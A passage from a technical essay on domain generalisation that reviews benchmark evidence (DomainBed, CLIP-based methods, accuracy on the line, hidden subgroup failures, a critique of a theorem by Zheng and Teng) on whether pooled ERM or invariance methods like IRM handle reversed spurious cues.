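| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
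| Held-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat pooled ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any rule. Their version of pooled ERM also beat the best published averages on all four datasets where they compared them. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that rival methods might also gain from these changes.

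IRM had a large advantage on Coloured MNIST when its settings were chosen using the test environment. On the other six datasets, with settings chosen the same way, it averaged 69.0% against 70.7% for pooled ERM. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Coloured MNIST is also the only one of the seven in which the environment affects the relation between image and label. In the others, a new environment changes the images but probably not the right label for a given image. This is covariate shift, under which Ahuja and colleagues found no clear advantage for IRM, so the near-tie on those six datasets is roughly what theory predicts. It gives little information about how invariance methods would perform under a reversal.

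Zhou and colleagues later described the shifts in DomainBed as subtle and high-dimensional, and contrasted them with the strong, simple cues in Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that measurements made for NICO++, a newer benchmark of 200,000 images, showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

Even NICO++ may contain few harmful reversals. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten algorithms for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data, and almost all did well on NICO++. One explanation it offers is that the changing backgrounds mostly alter the inputs rather than the relation between inputs and labels.

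### Better pretraining

The usual reference point is still the DomainBed result, repeated in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), that carefully implemented pooled ERM can match or exceed many specialised methods. But pooled ERM is no longer the best method on these datasets if the network starts from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared methods on five DomainBed datasets, starting each method from the same version of CLIP. They also split the test images by how closely CLIP matched each image to its correct label before further training.

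| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood beats pooled ERM by 12.6 points without comparing environments. It averages the newly trained weights with CLIP's original ones and uses CLIP's text encoder to guide its outputs. CORAL, which does compare environments, is slightly worse than pooled ERM. Training with pooled ERM leaves CLIP less accurate than it was at the start, so much of CLIPood's advantage probably comes from preserving what CLIP had already learned.

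This makes it harder to say what counts as a new environment. Teterwak and colleagues found evidence that CLIP's training data, about 400 million captioned images, include images like those in the test environments. If so, sketches and paintings are hardly new to CLIP. On PACS, CLIPood reaches 96.8%, almost the same as the 97.2% for a model also trained on the test environment. On Terra Incognita the figures are 58.5% and 92.4%, so an unfamiliar wildlife camera is still a serious problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) had already listed pretrained weights as one of the defects in DomainBed's protocol, because they may leak information about the test data.

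### When accuracy rises everywhere

On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the training environments are also the most accurate in new ones. This is called *accuracy on the line*, because the models fall near a straight line on a suitably scaled plot of one accuracy against the other. Some researchers have taken this pattern as a sign that harmful environmental features are rare in practice.

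An invented example in the Gaussian model shows how the pattern depends on the shift. One invariant and one environmental feature each have mean ±1 and variance 1 in training. Three models each give the invariant feature a weight of 1 but differ in the weight they give the environmental feature. In one new environment, the environmental feature's mean shrinks to ±0.8, and in another its sign reverses.

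| Weight on environmental feature | Training accuracy | Accuracy if cue weakens | Accuracy if cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 89% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 90% | 50% |

If the cue only weakens, the ranking of the models stays the same and the model that relies on the cue most scores best, but if the cue reverses, so does the ranking. A benchmark with only mild shifts would therefore make pooled ERM look good whether or not it relies on the background.

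Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this has happened. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on unstable features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They also audit leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. Most still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are the wrong tests for detecting this reliance. They list the few suitable datasets they found, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones.

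Their argument explains why pooled ERM could win on benchmarks and still fail under a reversal, but it isn't evidence that reversals are common. A benchmark made up only of reversals would test the worst-case framing well but would be a poor guide to the average new environment. Someone who believes that new hospitals are further draws from Q would want reversals to appear in a benchmark as often as Q produces them, which could be very rarely.

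The pattern also depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose all the models rely on the background equally, but some recognise shapes better. The better ones will be more accurate in both training and test environments, even if the relationship between background and label reverses. So accuracy on the line can't rule out a harmful reversal by itself.

### What an average can hide

Average accuracy can hide a reversal even when the benchmark contains one. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) trained networks on a small version of Coloured MNIST in which colour disagreed with the label at the usual rates, 10% and 20% in training and 90% in the new environment.

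| Method | 10% | 20% | 90% (new) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 83.6% | 79.2% | 28.3% | 63.7% |
| IRM | 85.2% | 82.1% | 15.2% | 60.8% |
| Pooled ERM on greyscale images | 64.6% | 66.2% | 64.5% | 65.1% |

Pooled ERM is 1.4 points behind the greyscale model on the mean and 36 points behind in the new environment. IRM does worst there, failing in this case at the task it was designed for. Zheng and Teng took their settings from DomainBed and didn't tune them for each method. IRMv1 had done far better in the original experiment, with settings chosen partly on the test environment. These results give some support to both explanations of the DomainBed result, that its datasets contain few reversals and that IRM is unreliable without tuning that a real learner couldn't do.

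An average over the images within one test environment can also mislead. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several datasets and searched the test images for a subset on which the models with higher training-environment accuracy (measured on held-out examples) did worse. Because a search could find such a subset by chance, they used some models to find it and others to check it.

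For chest X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole test set, but −0.60 on a subset with about three quarters of the images. The table shows the largest subset found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Test examples | Share in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | about 75% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | about 50% |
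| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | about 40% |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | about 30% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | about 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | about 6% |

Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not simply the hardest ones. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rejected images looked more like the training data, with bobcats centred and in daylight. In the X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the area around the heart).

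Three quarters of the images can have a negative correlation while the whole set has a strongly positive one, because correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far they move. If a better model loses 2 points of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains 30 points on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by about 5 points. The correlations alone don't show how much accuracy the better models lose on the subsets. The subsets came from a search and don't correspond to any actual hospital, although a hospital that treats many patients with pleural conditions might have a similar mix of images.

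### Whether differences between training environments help pooled ERM

Zheng and Teng propose another explanation for pooled ERM's success. They argue that when the training environments differ enough from one another, pooled ERM learns something close to the invariant predictor. They measure the difference between two environments by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P;Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right]$$

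where p and q are the probabilities (or densities) that P and Q give to the same example. It is zero if the environments are identical. For Coloured MNIST environments with disagreement rates of 10% and 20%, it is about 0.04, and for rates of 10% and 50% it is about 0.37.

Their Theorem 1 assumes noise-free labels and a divergence of at most α between any two of the E training environments. It then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any predictor is more than a small distance from the correct labelling rule in at most a share

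$$1 - \frac{\alpha+\log 2}{\log(E-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}}$$

of environments, provided that α is at most log((E − 1)/2). The bound falls as α rises, which Zheng and Teng take to mean that more shift is better.

The theorem can't be right as stated. With 1,001 environments, α = 6.2 and δ = 5%, its upper bound is about 4%, yet it covers any predictor, including one that gets every label wrong in every environment. The proof uses Fano's lemma, which gives a lower limit on how often a predictor must err, as if it gave an upper limit. Also, α only caps the divergence, so both nearly identical and very different environments can satisfy the condition.

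Their Proposition 1 states that pooled least squares gives the invariant predictor if the causal relation between inputs and label is linear and the same everywhere. This holds if the inputs include the label's causes, none of its effects, and no hidden variable interferes. When an effect is available, pooled ERM will generally use it. Zheng and Teng show this themselves in an example with one cause and one effect of the label. If b is the variance of the noise in the label and c the variance of the extra noise in the effect, the effect gets a weight of

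$$\frac{b}{b+c}$$

With b = 1, the weight is 0.5 at c = 1 and about 0.09 at c = 10. The noise in the effect pushes the weight towards zero. A single environment with c = 10 would lower the weight just as much as many different ones.

Zheng and Teng changed the second Coloured MNIST training environment so that colour disagreed with the label in 50% of images instead of 20%. Accuracy in the reversed environment rose from 28.3% to 49.5% for pooled ERM and from 15.2% to 57.4% for IRM. In ten further runs with pooled ERM, they widened the gap between the two training environments' disagreement rates from 0.10 to 0.55. Accuracy in the reversed environment rose from 28% to 56%, while accuracy in the first training environment fell from 84% to 73%.

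Pooled ERM, however, ignores which environment an image came from, so the difference between environments can't be the direct cause. Two equally large environments with rates of 10% and 50% produce the same pool as two with a rate of 30% each, which have no shift between them. Instead, colour became less reliable on average. With rates of 10% and 20%, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images, and shape in only 75%. With rates of 10% and 50%, colour agrees in 70%, so shape becomes the better cue.

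An experiment in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) fits this explanation. Adding a third training environment in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time left a large gap between the worst and the median environment. Adding one in which colour agreed only 20% of the time nearly closed the gap. If the three environments are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the pooled training data in the first case and about 63% in the second.

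So pooled ERM can do well on a benchmark simply because the training environments contain enough counterexamples to weaken the misleading cue. Its success then depends on how common those counterexamples are, as in the earlier example with the two cow predictors. IRM, by contrast, uses the environment labels, so it can benefit from the variation between environments itself.

### Whether the features are already good enough

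Invariance methods like IRM usually retrain the whole network. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld and colleagues question whether this is necessary. They trained networks by pooled ERM, froze the features, and refitted only the final linear layer with labelled data that included the test environment. They found that the refitted networks did very well in the test environment, and concluded that pooled ERM may already learn good enough features and that the main difficulty is combining them in a way that works in other environments.

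Refitting with labels from the test environment shows that the features contain the necessary information, but a domain generalisation learner doesn't have those labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the features separately in each environment to make the environments more alike, then fitting one linear predictor to the adjusted features. In their tests, this did at least as well as earlier methods.

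The Waterbirds results of Wang, Si and colleagues also support the idea, since ISR-Cov greatly improved worst-group accuracy by replacing only the classifier. The results of Teterwak and colleagues suggest a limit. On the images that CLIP matched poorly to their labels, even CLIPood scored almost 19 points below a model trained on the test environment. They take this as evidence that current methods exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones. But the model trained on the test environment could update its whole network, so the gap could come from CLIPood's features, its classifier or both.

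### How often a new hospital resembles the old ones

Chest X-rays and tumour slides come closest to the problem of the new clinic. Salaudeen and colleagues trained X-ray models on four collections from different hospital systems and tested them on a fifth. The correlation of 0.86 makes the fifth look much like another draw, since choosing the model with the best accuracy at the old hospitals would usually work well. This doesn't hold for every kind of patient, because the correlation is negative in one subset.

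The tumour slides came from five hospitals, two of which were kept for testing. The same 944 models were tested on both, and the largest subset with a negative correlation made up about 25% of the slides from one hospital and 40% of those from the other. The shift at one new hospital therefore predicts the shift at another only imperfectly.

One or two test hospitals are far too few to estimate how often a new site resembles the old ones. Even if a predictor worked at all five of a random sample of new hospitals, it could still fail at up to 45% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence. Eastwood and colleagues tested on 48 wildlife cameras, which give a somewhat better idea of the spread. Pooled ERM's loss was more than twice its average at about one camera in ten, and four times its average at the worst camera. This looks more like random draws from a long-tailed distribution than a general reversal,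 though cameras may be a poor guide to hospitals.

Archived data can also differ from the data a deployed model receives at the same hospital. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model that relies on the tube could do well on archived scans from many hospitals, because treated patients at all of them have tubes, but it would miss undiagnosed patients, who don't have one yet.
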